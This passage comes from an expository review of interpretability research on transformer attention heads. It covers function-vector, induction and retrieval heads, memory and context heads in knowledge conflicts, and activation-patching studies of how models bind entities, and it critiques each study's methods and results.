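The model may be using a head even if removing it has little effect, because self-repair can hide the loss. Removing groups of heads helps, but researchers have to find the right group. Franco and Crovella instead left the model intact and traced much of the same circuit from ordinary runs. They found which earlier heads wrote the parts of each vector that raised a later head's attention score. This avoids self-repair because no head is removed, but it can't show whether the model would still give the same answer without a particular head.

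Even without the model's usual copying heads, the backup heads that act like name-movers copy "Mary" from the prompt, so the answer still depends on that word.

### Heads that carry the task

In other prompts, the answer isn't in the text, so a model can't copy it. To continue "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" with "slow", the model has to work out from the examples that the task is to give opposites. Prompts that show the task through examples are called few-shot prompts.

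In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues looked for heads that carry a representation of the task itself. They mainly used GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and their method has four steps.

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and average each head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small", which hides the task.
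3. In a run with shuffled answers, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises. Repeat this for every head.
4. Add up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects across tasks.

The sum is the function vector. Adding it to the residual stream in an unrelated prompt can make the model perform the task without any examples. Because this experiment adds information instead of removing it, it shows that these heads can convey a task, but not that the model depends on them in a normal run.

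Which heads are on the list also depends on how they are selected. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* selects heads by how far their outputs depart from the mean-field prediction, and builds the vector from those departures. With different prompts, between seven and all ten of the selected heads stayed the same.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used ablation to compare function-vector heads with induction heads. In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they scored every head as both types and took the top 2% for each. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. Yet the typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and the typical induction head ranked in the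 same range on function-vector score.

This correlation affects the ablations. Yin and Steinhardt tested 19 tasks using few-shot prompts with ten examples each. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did. But when they kept the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop. The gap between the effects of removing the two types grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

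The protected heads include those that do both jobs, so this result applies only to heads that mainly perform induction. Self-repair could also hide part of these heads' contribution. That is less likely when researchers remove up to 20% of all heads at once, and self-repair did not prevent the damage from removing function-vector heads.

The result conflicts with a common reading of Olsson and colleagues, but less with what they measured. They studied the drop in loss between early and late tokens and deliberately did not use few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt found that, on this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, neither type clearly mattered more than random heads, which is harder to reconcile with the earlier ablations in small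 models. The two studies used different models and removed heads differently, so it is unclear which is right.

Copies of seven Pythia models saved during training suggest a link between induction heads and function-vector heads. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction.

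Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help a model learn the more flexible mechanism. Alternatively, the same heads may perform both functions throughout training, with induction becoming less visible as their attention spreads. Removing heads from a trained model can't show whether the model needed them earlier to learn. Testing that would require removing induction heads during training, which Yin and Steinhardt leave to future work.

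## Experiments that remove retrieval heads in long documents

The heads that copy "Mary" do so from about a dozen words back, but to answer a question about a contract or a pile of search results, a model may have to copy from a sentence tens of thousands of tokens away. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced much of this long-range copying to a small set of heads, which they named retrieval heads. When these heads are removed, the model often produces a made-up answer even though the right one is still in its context.

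### A score for copying

Wu and colleagues planted a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. One of their planted sentences recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. At each step of the model's answer, they checked which position each head gave its largest attention weight. The head scores a hit if that position lies in the planted sentence and holds the same token that the model produces at that step. Then

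retrieval score = number of hits / number of tokens in the planted sentence

Suppose the planted text is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", the model repeats it exactly, and each word is one token. The table shows three invented heads.

| Head | Where its largest weight falls | Hits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | On the word being produced, except at "on" | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
| B | On the word being produced, but only at "sandwich", "Dolores" and "Park" | 3 of 10 | 0.3 |
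| C | On the first token of the whole text, at every step | 0 of 10 | 0 |

The score counts only the token with the largest attention weight. Head C might put 0.6 of its weight on the first token, an attention sink that contributes almost nothing, and the other 0.4 on the right word. It could then copy the answer at every step and still score 0. Like other measures based on attention weights, the score can't show that a head writes the word it reads.

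Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests on each model, using three planted sentences, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and 10 depths in the text. They averaged each head's scores and called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head. Three planted sentences is a small sample, but in a separate check on Mistral 7B, raising the number from 10 to 100 didn't change which heads they found.

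### Few heads, and mostly the same ones after further training

Wu and colleagues tested models from four open families (Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen). Between 45% and 73% of heads scored exactly 0, and another 25% to 52% scored between 0 and 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, and 0.1% to 0.8% scored above 0.5. (Their 2024 preprint had given only an upper limit of 5% for heads above 0.5.) In a model with 1,024 heads, 3% to 6% is roughly 30 to 60 retrieval heads, at most eight of which copy more than half of the planted sentence.

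Some retrieval heads work on almost any text, and others only on particular words. In a version of Llama 2 7B trained for long texts, 12 heads copied at least one token in every context tested. In a similar version of Yi-6B, 36 did.

Models largely keep the same retrieval heads after further training. The retrieval scores of a base model's heads correlated at 0.84 to 0.91 with those of the same heads in a variant trained for longer texts, for chat, or as part of a larger mixture-of-experts model. This suggests that models acquire retrieval heads during their original training, and that later training for long documents uses these existing heads.

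Between model families, the correlations were all below 0.1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to differences in training, but the correlations would probably be near zero anyway. Such a correlation has to pair heads by their position in the model, and the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so two models could have equally good retrieval heads in different positions.

### What fails without them

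To test whether models need these heads, Wu and colleagues masked them in order of score and ran new planted-sentence tests. The long-text version of Llama 2 7B scored 63.6 with the top 20 masked, compared with 94.7 when they masked 20 random non-retrieval heads. With about 50 masked, or roughly 5% of all heads, every model they tried scored below 50.

With the strongest retrieval heads masked, the models retrieved only part of the sentence, such as the sandwich without the park. When more heads were masked, they invented answers, and one recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. In these cases, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the start of the text, where there was nothing to retrieve. Even with all heads in place, models sometimes gave wrong answers because their retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong sentence.

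Jamba, a hybrid model, also did worse without its retrieval heads than without random ones. Its layers without attention evidently didn't replace them.

Copying a planted sentence is an artificial task, so Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on questions about recent news articles, which the model couldn't have seen in training. Its F1 score was between 55 and 57 both with all heads active and with random heads masked. The score fell to 47.5 with 50 retrieval heads masked and to 32.3 with 100 masked. Masking retrieval heads can also disrupt paraphrasing. When asked to paraphrase a sentence about a lake with healing waters, a model described an imaginary waterfall with 100 retrieval heads masked, but gave a fair paraphrase with 100 random heads masked.

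The next table shows the same model's accuracy, in percent, on school mathematics and on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On each test, the model either wrote out its reasoning first or answered directly.

| Test | All heads | 50 retrieval heads masked | 100 retrieval heads masked | 50 random heads masked | 100 random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with reasoning | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
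| Mathematics, direct answer | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Knowledge, with reasoning | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
| Knowledge, direct answer | 57.0 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 54.2 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that written reasoning depends on retrieval heads because each step has to fetch numbers and conditions from the question or earlier steps, while direct answers come mainly from stored knowledge. The knowledge test supports this contrast, since masking 50 retrieval heads left accuracy unchanged for direct answers and cut it by 17.5 points for answers with reasoning. The two rows for mathematics can't support it, because a model that gets 2.5% right has almost no accuracy to lose.

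Masking random heads also hurt reasoning. With 100 random heads masked, the mathematics score fell from 45.1% to 21.3%. On the four-option knowledge test, masking 100 heads, whether retrieval or random, brought the reasoning model close to the 25% expected from guessing. Any damage has more chances to cause an error in a long answer, so only the difference between masking retrieval heads and masking random heads is evidence about retrieval.

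One failure that Wu and colleagues print includes both retrieval errors and an arithmetic error. The question lists the prices of shorts, pants at $22.50, and shoes. With 100 retrieval heads removed, the model priced the pants at $22 and left out the shoes, as one would expect if it could no longer look up details. It also calculated 3 × 16.50 as 59.10 instead of 49.50, an error that misreading the question doesn't explain.

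### Different heads at different steps

An average over 600 tests can't show whether a head's role changes from one token to the next. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the same copying rule to each token separately. Their planted sentence contains a "magic word", a long random string that no model could have memorised. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copied the current token at an average step, with a standard deviation of nearly 8, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so in at least one step. The set also changed quickly. On average, only 28% of the heads active at either of two consecutive steps were active at both. In four other models this share was between 32% and 51%.

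The count of 238 includes every head that met the condition at least once, so it can only grow with more tests, and some of the matches may be accidental. Lin and colleagues still argue that the active heads extend well beyond any fixed list. Their evidence is the overlap between the active heads and fixed lists, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.35 with the 20 heads that had the highest average scores and 0.12 with the top 100.

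This fall comes from how overlap is calculated. If 13 active heads all belong to a list of 100, the overlap is 13/100, or 0.13, and it can't be higher. The observed 0.12 means that nearly all the active heads were on the list. Working back from the averages puts roughly two thirds of the active heads in the top 20 and about 96% in the top 100. The other four models give similar results for the top 100. So the heads that retrieve change from token to token, but they mostly come from a fixed pool that makes up a tenth of the model's heads.

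Lin and colleagues also claim that the heads active at a given step are irreplaceable. At each step they ran the model normally, identified the heads that copied the output token, masked them, and reran the step. This almost completely prevented the model from repeating the string. Masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list had a much smaller effect.

The comparison favours the first group because it includes only heads that were attending to the right token at that step, so masking them removes every head that meets the copying rule. On average, at least four of the 13 active heads lie outside the top 20, so masking 13 heads from the list leaves those in place. The test also counts an answer as wrong if one character differs. If masking spoiled one token in ten, a 20-token string would be fully correct only about 12% of the time. The result shows that the model needs some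 of its currently active copying heads. To show that the particular heads matter, one could mask an equal number of heads that had copied at the previous step, or vary which few active heads are left unmasked.

A second experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from several passages. It selected heads by the share of attention they gave to the relevant facts, leaving out attention sinks and nearby tokens. This method is less circular because a head could qualify without matching the token produced. Masking the heads that qualified at each step again did more harm than masking a fixed list. Selecting the heads still required knowing where the relevant facts were.

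The third claim is that the model plans its retrieval. Lin and colleagues compared the final vector at one step with the pattern of active heads at that step and later ones. They found the weighted sums of the vector's entries and of the heads' scores that correlate best with each other. The correlation was 0.97 at the same step, 0.93 one step later and 0.92 two steps later.

The figure for the same step is unsurprising, because the final vector is computed after the heads have run and contains what they wrote. The figures for later steps can be explained without planning. A model that is halfway through copying a long string will probably copy the next token too, so anything in the vector that indicates the model is partway through a string will predict that copying heads will be active a step or two later. Testing for planning would require altering the vector and checking whether different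 heads become active later.

Choosing heads at each step brought a modest practical gain. Lin and colleagues hid the passages from the model and used five heads to decide which parts to reveal. For Llama-3.1-8B, heads predicted at each step gave an F1 score of 0.56 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.51 for a fixed five. The advantage was below 0.02 in three other models, and the fixed heads did better in Llama-3.2-3B. Llama-3.1-8B's advantage also fell below 0.02 with 10 or 20 heads.

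### Heads that find a passage without copying it

The copying rule misses any head that finds a relevant passage when the answer reuses none of its words. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore score heads by how much attention the question itself gives to the relevant passages, before the model has written anything. For a question with n tokens,

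query-focused score = (1/n) × sum over question tokens of (total weight on the relevant passages)

If a question has four tokens and a head at those tokens puts 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 of its weight on the right passage, the head's score is the average, 0.3. Someone has to mark the relevant passages, but the calculation doesn't require an answer. Zhang and colleagues found the heads using 70 questions about long chat histories instead of planted sentences, because realistic texts contain other passages that look relevant.

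In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads on the query-focused score were also among the top 32 on the copying score. Masking the query-focused 32 made the model fail the planted-sentence test almost completely. Masking the copying 32 did much less damage, even though Zhang and colleagues chose those heads with the same test. This may be because the model has to find the right passage first, and many heads can then copy from it. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the mechanism.

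They also turned the heads into a search tool that ranks passages by the attention they receive from 16 heads. Some passages attract attention whatever the question is, so the tool subtracts the attention each passage gets when the question is "N/A". The table shows the percentage of needed passages that the tool found in the chat histories using different heads.

| Heads used | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
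|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| 16 copying heads | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| 16 query-focused heads, found with planted sentences | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| 16 query-focused heads, found with chat histories | 85.6 | 83.2 |

The new score and the realistic texts both helped. The new score accounted for most of the improvement over copying heads in Qwen, while the realistic texts contributed slightly more in Llama.

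A model can attend to the right passage and still fail to use it. On a test of whether claims about whole books are true, the query-focused heads of Llama-3.2-3B ranked 94.6% of the needed chapters in their top five, close to the 98.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. But when each model judged the claims using only its own top five chapters, the 3B model scored 24.4% and the 70B model scored 74.1%.

### Attempts to strengthen retrieval heads

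Two projects from 2026 tried to improve long-document performance through these heads, which also tests whether the heads limit it. *DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) began with an artificial task in which a model follows a path through a long list of links. At every step, exactly one entry gives the next stop. Qwen3-8B's accuracy per step fell from above 90% to about 20% as the list grew to 32,000 tokens. Its query-focused heads still ranked the right entry in their top 5% at most steps, but the share of attention on that entry dropped sharply. The top 5% is a generous limit, since it includes 50 entries in a list of 1,000. Still, these heads did far better than random ones, which suggests that the model often had a usable signal that its other heads didn't use.

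DySCO passes this signal to the other heads while the model is writing. For each new token, it

1. runs the model as far as the middle layers and averages the attention of the query-focused heads, with some carry-over from earlier steps;
2. selects the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% or 97.5% of this attention, up to 8,192 tokens;
3. adds the logarithm of a number β, which is greater than 1, to the attention score of each selected token in every head, and runs the whole model.

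Adding log β to a selected token's attention score before the softmax multiplies its weight by β relative to the unselected tokens. If the selected tokens receive 10% of a head's weight and β is 3, their share rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%.

On the path task with 16,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on complete paths rose from 19% to 33%. It reached only 20% when Ye and colleagues used random heads to select tokens, and 23% when they selected tokens once and kept them. This is good evidence that the choice of heads matters for this task and that the relevant tokens change as the model works through it. At 32,000 tokens, the method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 1% to 2%, but it raised the larger Qwen3-32B's from 21% to 33%.

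The difference between retrieval heads and random heads is smaller on realistic documents. On a set of reasoning questions about texts of up to 64,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 43.4 to 51.2. Using random heads for the selection instead raised it to 47.0, nearly half of the gain. Random heads still carry some information about what is relevant, and sharpening attention may help by itself.

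Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, changed the model's weights instead. They had each model answer ordinary user requests twice, once intact and once without its retrieval heads, and then trained it to prefer the answers it gave when intact. The requests averaged only 64 tokens, yet Llama-3.1-8B's score on a set of long-document tasks with 128,000 tokens rose from 46.40 to 48.68. The average copying score of the masked heads also rose by 0.051 after training, while the other heads hardly changed.

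Part of this improvement did not depend on retrieval heads. Masking the same number of other heads to produce the worse answers gave a score of 47.19, and taking those answers from a smaller model gave 47.53, half of the full gain. For Qwen3-8B at the same length, masking retrieval heads to produce the worse answers raised the score from 44.73 to 45.62, and masking random heads raised it to 45.86. At most shorter lengths, however, the model trained with random heads masked scored lower than it had before this training. The result that looks strongest, a 70% improvement in writing answers with citations, was a rise from 3.09 to 5.25 out of 100.

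Ma and Okazaki report larger gains in models whose copying scores are concentrated in fewer heads. A plausible explanation is that when many heads do the copying, the remaining heads can compensate for those removed, so the model's answers before and after removal differ less and give it less to learn from. But the evidence comes from four models, and one model's scores aren't comparable with the others'.

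### When the document contradicts what the model has learned

In the planted-sentence tests, the model can't answer from what it learned in training. Many real documents cover subjects it did learn about, and they sometimes contradict what it learned. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024, *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*) studied such contradictions with prompts like "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" They used only questions that the model could answer correctly without the false sentence, so "Paris" meant it had used stored knowledge and "Rome" meant it had used the context.

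The first experiment blocked attention from the last position to particular words in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. When the model had answered "Paris", blocking attention to the false "Rome" in the middle and later layers made "Paris" more likely, as expected. Blocking attention to "France" in the false sentence made "Paris" less likely, so the model relied partly on that sentence to produce the answer "Paris".

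Mixing explains how this can happen. Jin and colleagues found that the early MLP layers matter most for enriching the words of the prompt. This enrichment may add stored facts about France to the vector at "France", and a later head that reads this position can then pick up "Paris", although the word never occurs in the prompt. So even a head that puts all its weight on a retrieved document may be fetching something the model learned in training, and neither its attention map nor a citation based on the map would show whether it is.

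Jin and colleagues then looked for individual heads that favoured one answer over the other. In the later layers they found memory heads, which support the stored answer, and context heads, which support the answer in the text. They used path patching to select heads to remove in eight models. Removing context heads raised the average share of stored answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, while removing memory heads raised the average share of answers from the text from 50.3% to 88.8%.

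Later work builds on the same division. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) used attribution scores to sort heads into in-context heads and parametric heads. Some in-context heads process the instruction and others fetch information from the prompt, while parametric heads supply stored facts. ReDeEP, a 2024 method for detecting answers that the retrieved documents don't support, estimates how much certain copying heads bring in from the documents and how much the MLP layers add from stored knowledge. An answer looks suspect when the first estimate is low and the second is high. This pattern appears across many answers, but it doesn't establish where any single answer came from.

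*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) disputes the idea that each head draws on only one source. Earlier experiments mostly used a single false sentence. Li and colleagues added a harder case, a coherent passage with invented evidence for the false answer, and models almost always give that answer after reading it. They removed heads one at a time from Gemma-2b, a small Google model, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the text's answer in the single-sentence case.

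| Head removed | Single sentence: text's answer | Single sentence: stored answer | Coherent passage: text's answer | Coherent passage: stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

With a single false sentence, removing the four heads made the stored answer less likely. With the coherent passage, removing the last two made the answer in the text less likely instead, so removing them as "memory heads" to make the model follow its documents would have made it follow that passage less.

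The table covers four heads in one model on questions about capitals, and Li and colleagues used zero ablation, which can do unrelated damage. It still shows that a head's label from one kind of prompt may not hold for another. In their explanation, a head's effect depends on what earlier layers have written into the vectors it reads. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that the same "France" position can supply a stored fact or help the model find the false one.

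Removing more heads did not always raise the probability of the stored answer further. In the coherent-passage case, that probability was 0.03 with no heads removed. The most useful single removal raised it to 0.12, and the top three together raised it to 0.24, but the top ten together raised it only to 0.14. Each removal changed the input of later heads, so some removals that had helped alone worked against each other.

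Li and colleagues' steering method avoids part of this problem by using only heads whose effect has the same direction whether the context contains no conflict, a single false sentence or a coherent false passage. It runs the model twice, saves these heads' outputs from the unmodified first run, and adds scaled copies of them in the second. In their tests this nearly always restored the stored answer, even when a coherent passage contradicted it. The user still has to decide in advance whether to trust the document or the model's memory.

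## Experiments that swap internal states

Removing an attention head can show that a model relies on it, but rarely shows what information the head handles. Patching instead replaces one of the model's internal vectors with one from a run on another text. Each theory about what the vector encodes predicts a particular wrong answer, so the experimenter can test the theories by checking which answer the model gives.

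Researchers have used swaps to study many abilities, including arithmetic and factual recall. Swaps are also a standard way to study binding, which is how a model keeps track of which facts in a text belong together.

### Three theories and their wrong answers

A model that reads "Ann has the cup, Ben has the key. Who has the key?" should answer "Ben". At some middle layer, the vector at the last position must hold information that lets later heads find that name. It might hold the object itself ("key"), the object's place in the list (second), or a pointer to the object's owner that matches only the vector at "Ben".

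To find out, one patches in the vector from the same layer at the last position of a second text. The table shows the answer each theory predicts.

| Second text | Vector carries the object | Vector carries the order | Vector carries a pointer to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ben has the key, Ann has the cup. Who has the key?" | Ben | Ann | Ben |
| "Ann has the key, Ben has the cup. Who has the cup?" | Ann | Ben | Ben |
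| "Ben has the cup, Ann has the key. Who has the key?" | Ben | Ben | Ann |

For each second text, only one theory predicts "Ann". In the first two rows, the right answer to both the original and the second text is "Ben", so an answer of "Ann" is hard to explain any other way. The third row is weaker evidence, because "Ann" is the right answer to the second text and the vector might just contain her name. A second text in which Dan has the key can test whether the vector contains a name or only a pointer. The model will answer "Dan" if the vector contains the name, whereas a pointer would match nothing in the original text.

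### Labels that link a name to a fact

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) tested whether models attach the same label to things that belong together. Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30b, an open model from Meta. In the main task, Feng and Steinhardt told the model that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked for Bob's city. They proposed that the model adds one label to the vectors at "Alice" and "France" and another to those at "Bob" and "Thailand", and answers by finding the country whose label matches that of the name in the question.

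They first replaced the vectors at "France" in every layer with those at the first country in another text. The model then gave that country's capital for Alice, and its answer for Bob stayed the same. So the vectors at a country hold both the country and whatever links it to a name.

To change only the label, they averaged the vectors at the first and second countries over 500 samples and subtracted the first average from the second, so that the countries themselves cancelled out. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the two labels. They did the same for names. The table shows how often the model still followed the original pairing.

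| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Both, using random vectors of the same length | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Swapping one set of labels made the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and swapping both sets restored the original pairing. Damaging the vectors wouldn't produce both results.

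The labels also work across tasks. In a version with three people, where guessing gives 0.33, labels taken from the same task gave 0.88 accuracy. Labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71, and labels from short biographies only 0.47. Feng and Steinhardt found such labels in all the larger Pythia and LLaMA models they tested, but also one question-answering task that is solved by a different mechanism.

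Altering the position encoding so that the two names traded places hardly changed the answers, so the label is not the token's position number. It could still stand for "first pair" or "second pair", which the model would assign as it reads the text. Later studies support this interpretation.

### Lookbacks in stories about beliefs

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a two-stage lookup. In their stories, Bob might fill one opaque container with beer before Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to name the drink that a character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if the character couldn't know. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, and each covered 80 cases that the model answered correctly.

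In a lookback, the model copies one piece of reference information to two positions. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier position alongside content that the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later position that needs the content. A head there forms its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses, attends to the position whose address matches, and copies the content forward. An induction head works similarly but builds its query from the current token, whereas in a lookback earlier heads have to supply both the pointer and the address.

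For a question about Carla's container, the proposed steps are:

1. While reading the story, the model records at "coffee" that this drink goes with the second character and the second container, and that it is the second drink.
2. At the end of the question, it uses the order of Carla and her container to find this record, and fetches only "second drink".
3. It then uses "second drink" as a pointer to find the position of "coffee" and fetches the word.

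To test the last step, Prakash and colleagues used a second story in which Carla came first and the drinks were new, so that the right answer was "tea". They copied the vector from the last position of this story into the same position in the original run. When they did this at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. "Beer" is not the right answer to either story, so the vector must have carried the drink's place in the sequence rather than the drink itself. After layer 56 the same swap produced "tea", so by then the model had retrieved the word.

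In some layers, swaps had an effect only in combination. Some stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions, which changes what he knows. Swapping the vectors at this sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and swapping those at the question and answer changed it after layer 31. In layers 24 to 31, neither swap worked alone, but swapping both did. Prakash and colleagues explain that a pointer from one run doesn't match an address from another. A swap that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a position is irrelevant.

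### Longer lists and mixed pointers

When a list has only two or three items, their order alone can explain a model's answers. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) extended the lists to 20 groups and tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It tested all nine on two tasks and two of them on eight more.

With more items, one swap can separate all three theories. For example, the original text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second text asks what Ann loves, but there Ann comes second and loves pie. An answer of "jam" after the swap means the vector carried Ann's position, "ale" means it carried her name, and "pie" means it carried a pointer to the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

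In Gemma-2-2b-it, order largely determined the answer when it indicated the first or last group. When it indicated a group in the middle of the list, it explained only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers were items close to the position that order indicated.

Whether the model relies more on the lexical or the reflexive mechanism depends on the order of words within a group. In "Ben has the key", the causal mask prevents the vector at "Ben" from containing anything about the key, so a head can't find "Ben" by searching for "key". The model instead stores a pointer to "Ben" at "key", then copies it to the word "key" in the question. When researchers blocked this copying in layers 8 to 12, accuracy fell to 6%. If the answer comes after the question's item in the group, the answer's vector can contain that item, so the copying isn't needed. In that case, accuracy was 90% even when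 researchers blocked, in every layer, the question's item from reading any listed item.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also ran the test with an answer that is absent from the original text. Swapping the vector in the last layer before retrieval did not make the model give the absent word, but swapping it one layer later did. This is good evidence that the earlier vector held a pointer to the word rather than the word itself.

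They summarise the mixture in a formula that gives each item i a score:

score of i = a × (height at i of a bell curve centred on the place that the order indicates) + b (if the lexical mechanism indicates i) + c (if the reflexive mechanism indicates i)

The bell curve is wide for items in the middle of the list and narrow for those near the end. The weights b and c also vary with the item's place in the list. After fitting the formula to Gemma-2-2b-it, Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored how closely its predicted probabilities matched the model's, with 1 meaning identical. The formula scored 0.95 on average, and a rule that puts all the probability on the place indicated by order scored 0.44.

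That rule is a weak baseline, since spreading the probability evenly over the list scored 0.50. The bell curve alone scored 0.69 to 0.84, depending on which item in a group was the answer. The two other mechanisms therefore matter, but less than the main comparison suggests. The three mechanisms normally agree in ordinary text, but the swaps make them disagree, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how often the model makes mistakes.

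Filler sentences weakened the lexical mechanism. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, order carried almost no information about the first half of the list, except for the first group. This may help explain why models often miss facts in the middle of long texts, though the test covered only one small model on one task.

### Fetching an address before the answer

If the account of lookbacks is right, heads at the last position read from the position of "coffee" at two different depths. At the earlier depth they retrieve only the information that it is the second drink, and at the later one they retrieve the word itself. An attention map would show the same link both times. The later link is easier to interpret because the model then writes the word, but by that point the vector at the last position already specifies which drink to retrieve. The model chose between coffee and beer by matching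 the character and container in the question with those in the story, and the head that finally copies "coffee" need not read those words.

Removing that last head might prevent the answer without showing why the model chose coffee over beer. A similar division between heads would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that masking the heads that locate a passage did more damage than masking the heads that copy from it. The swaps can't confirm this because they replace the whole vector at a position, which identifies positions and layers but not individual heads.

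### Swaps that activate a dormant pathway

Researchers often want to narrow a result to a subspace, meaning one or a few directions within a vector. A common method is to search for the direction that, when swapped, most changes the output in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this search can find a direction the model doesn't use in normal runs.

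Their simplest example is a network that returns its input x. It has three internal numbers, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0 in normal operation, so all the information passes through the third. If we take a run with input 1 and swap in the values from a run with input 5, but only along the diagonal between the first two numbers, the internal state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the difference in the unused first number pushes the second away from 0. The swap therefore misleadingly suggests that the diagonal carries the input.

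Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. They searched for a direction that encodes which name came first, both in an MLP layer that contributes little to the task and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

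| Part swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| Best single direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction, without the part that is disconnected from later processing | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, part of a direction is "disconnected" if the three name-mover heads can't read it in their queries. The direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping all of the layer's activations slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which all information at a position must pass through, and checking the result by other means.

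Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but consider this unlikely. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Geiger is also an author of the conference version of the paper being criticized, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

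Another reply is to choose subspaces differently. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that vary independently of each other, rather than those with the largest effect. In the toy network, the diagonal would fail this test because it varies together with the third number.

Working in the residual stream may not be enough, though. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that swapping along even the direction Makelov and colleagues accept has a larger effect than swapping the whole vector, so part of that effect may not occur in normal runs. Checking how far the vector moves wouldn't reveal the problem, because a swap along one direction never moves it further than a full swap does.

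The objection applies only weakly to the three binding studies. In their main swaps, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced whole vectors. Prakash and colleagues got the same changes in the answer whether they swapped whole vectors or the subspaces they had searched for. Feng and Steinhardt changed vectors along particular directions, but they calculated those directions from averages instead of searching for ones with a large effect.

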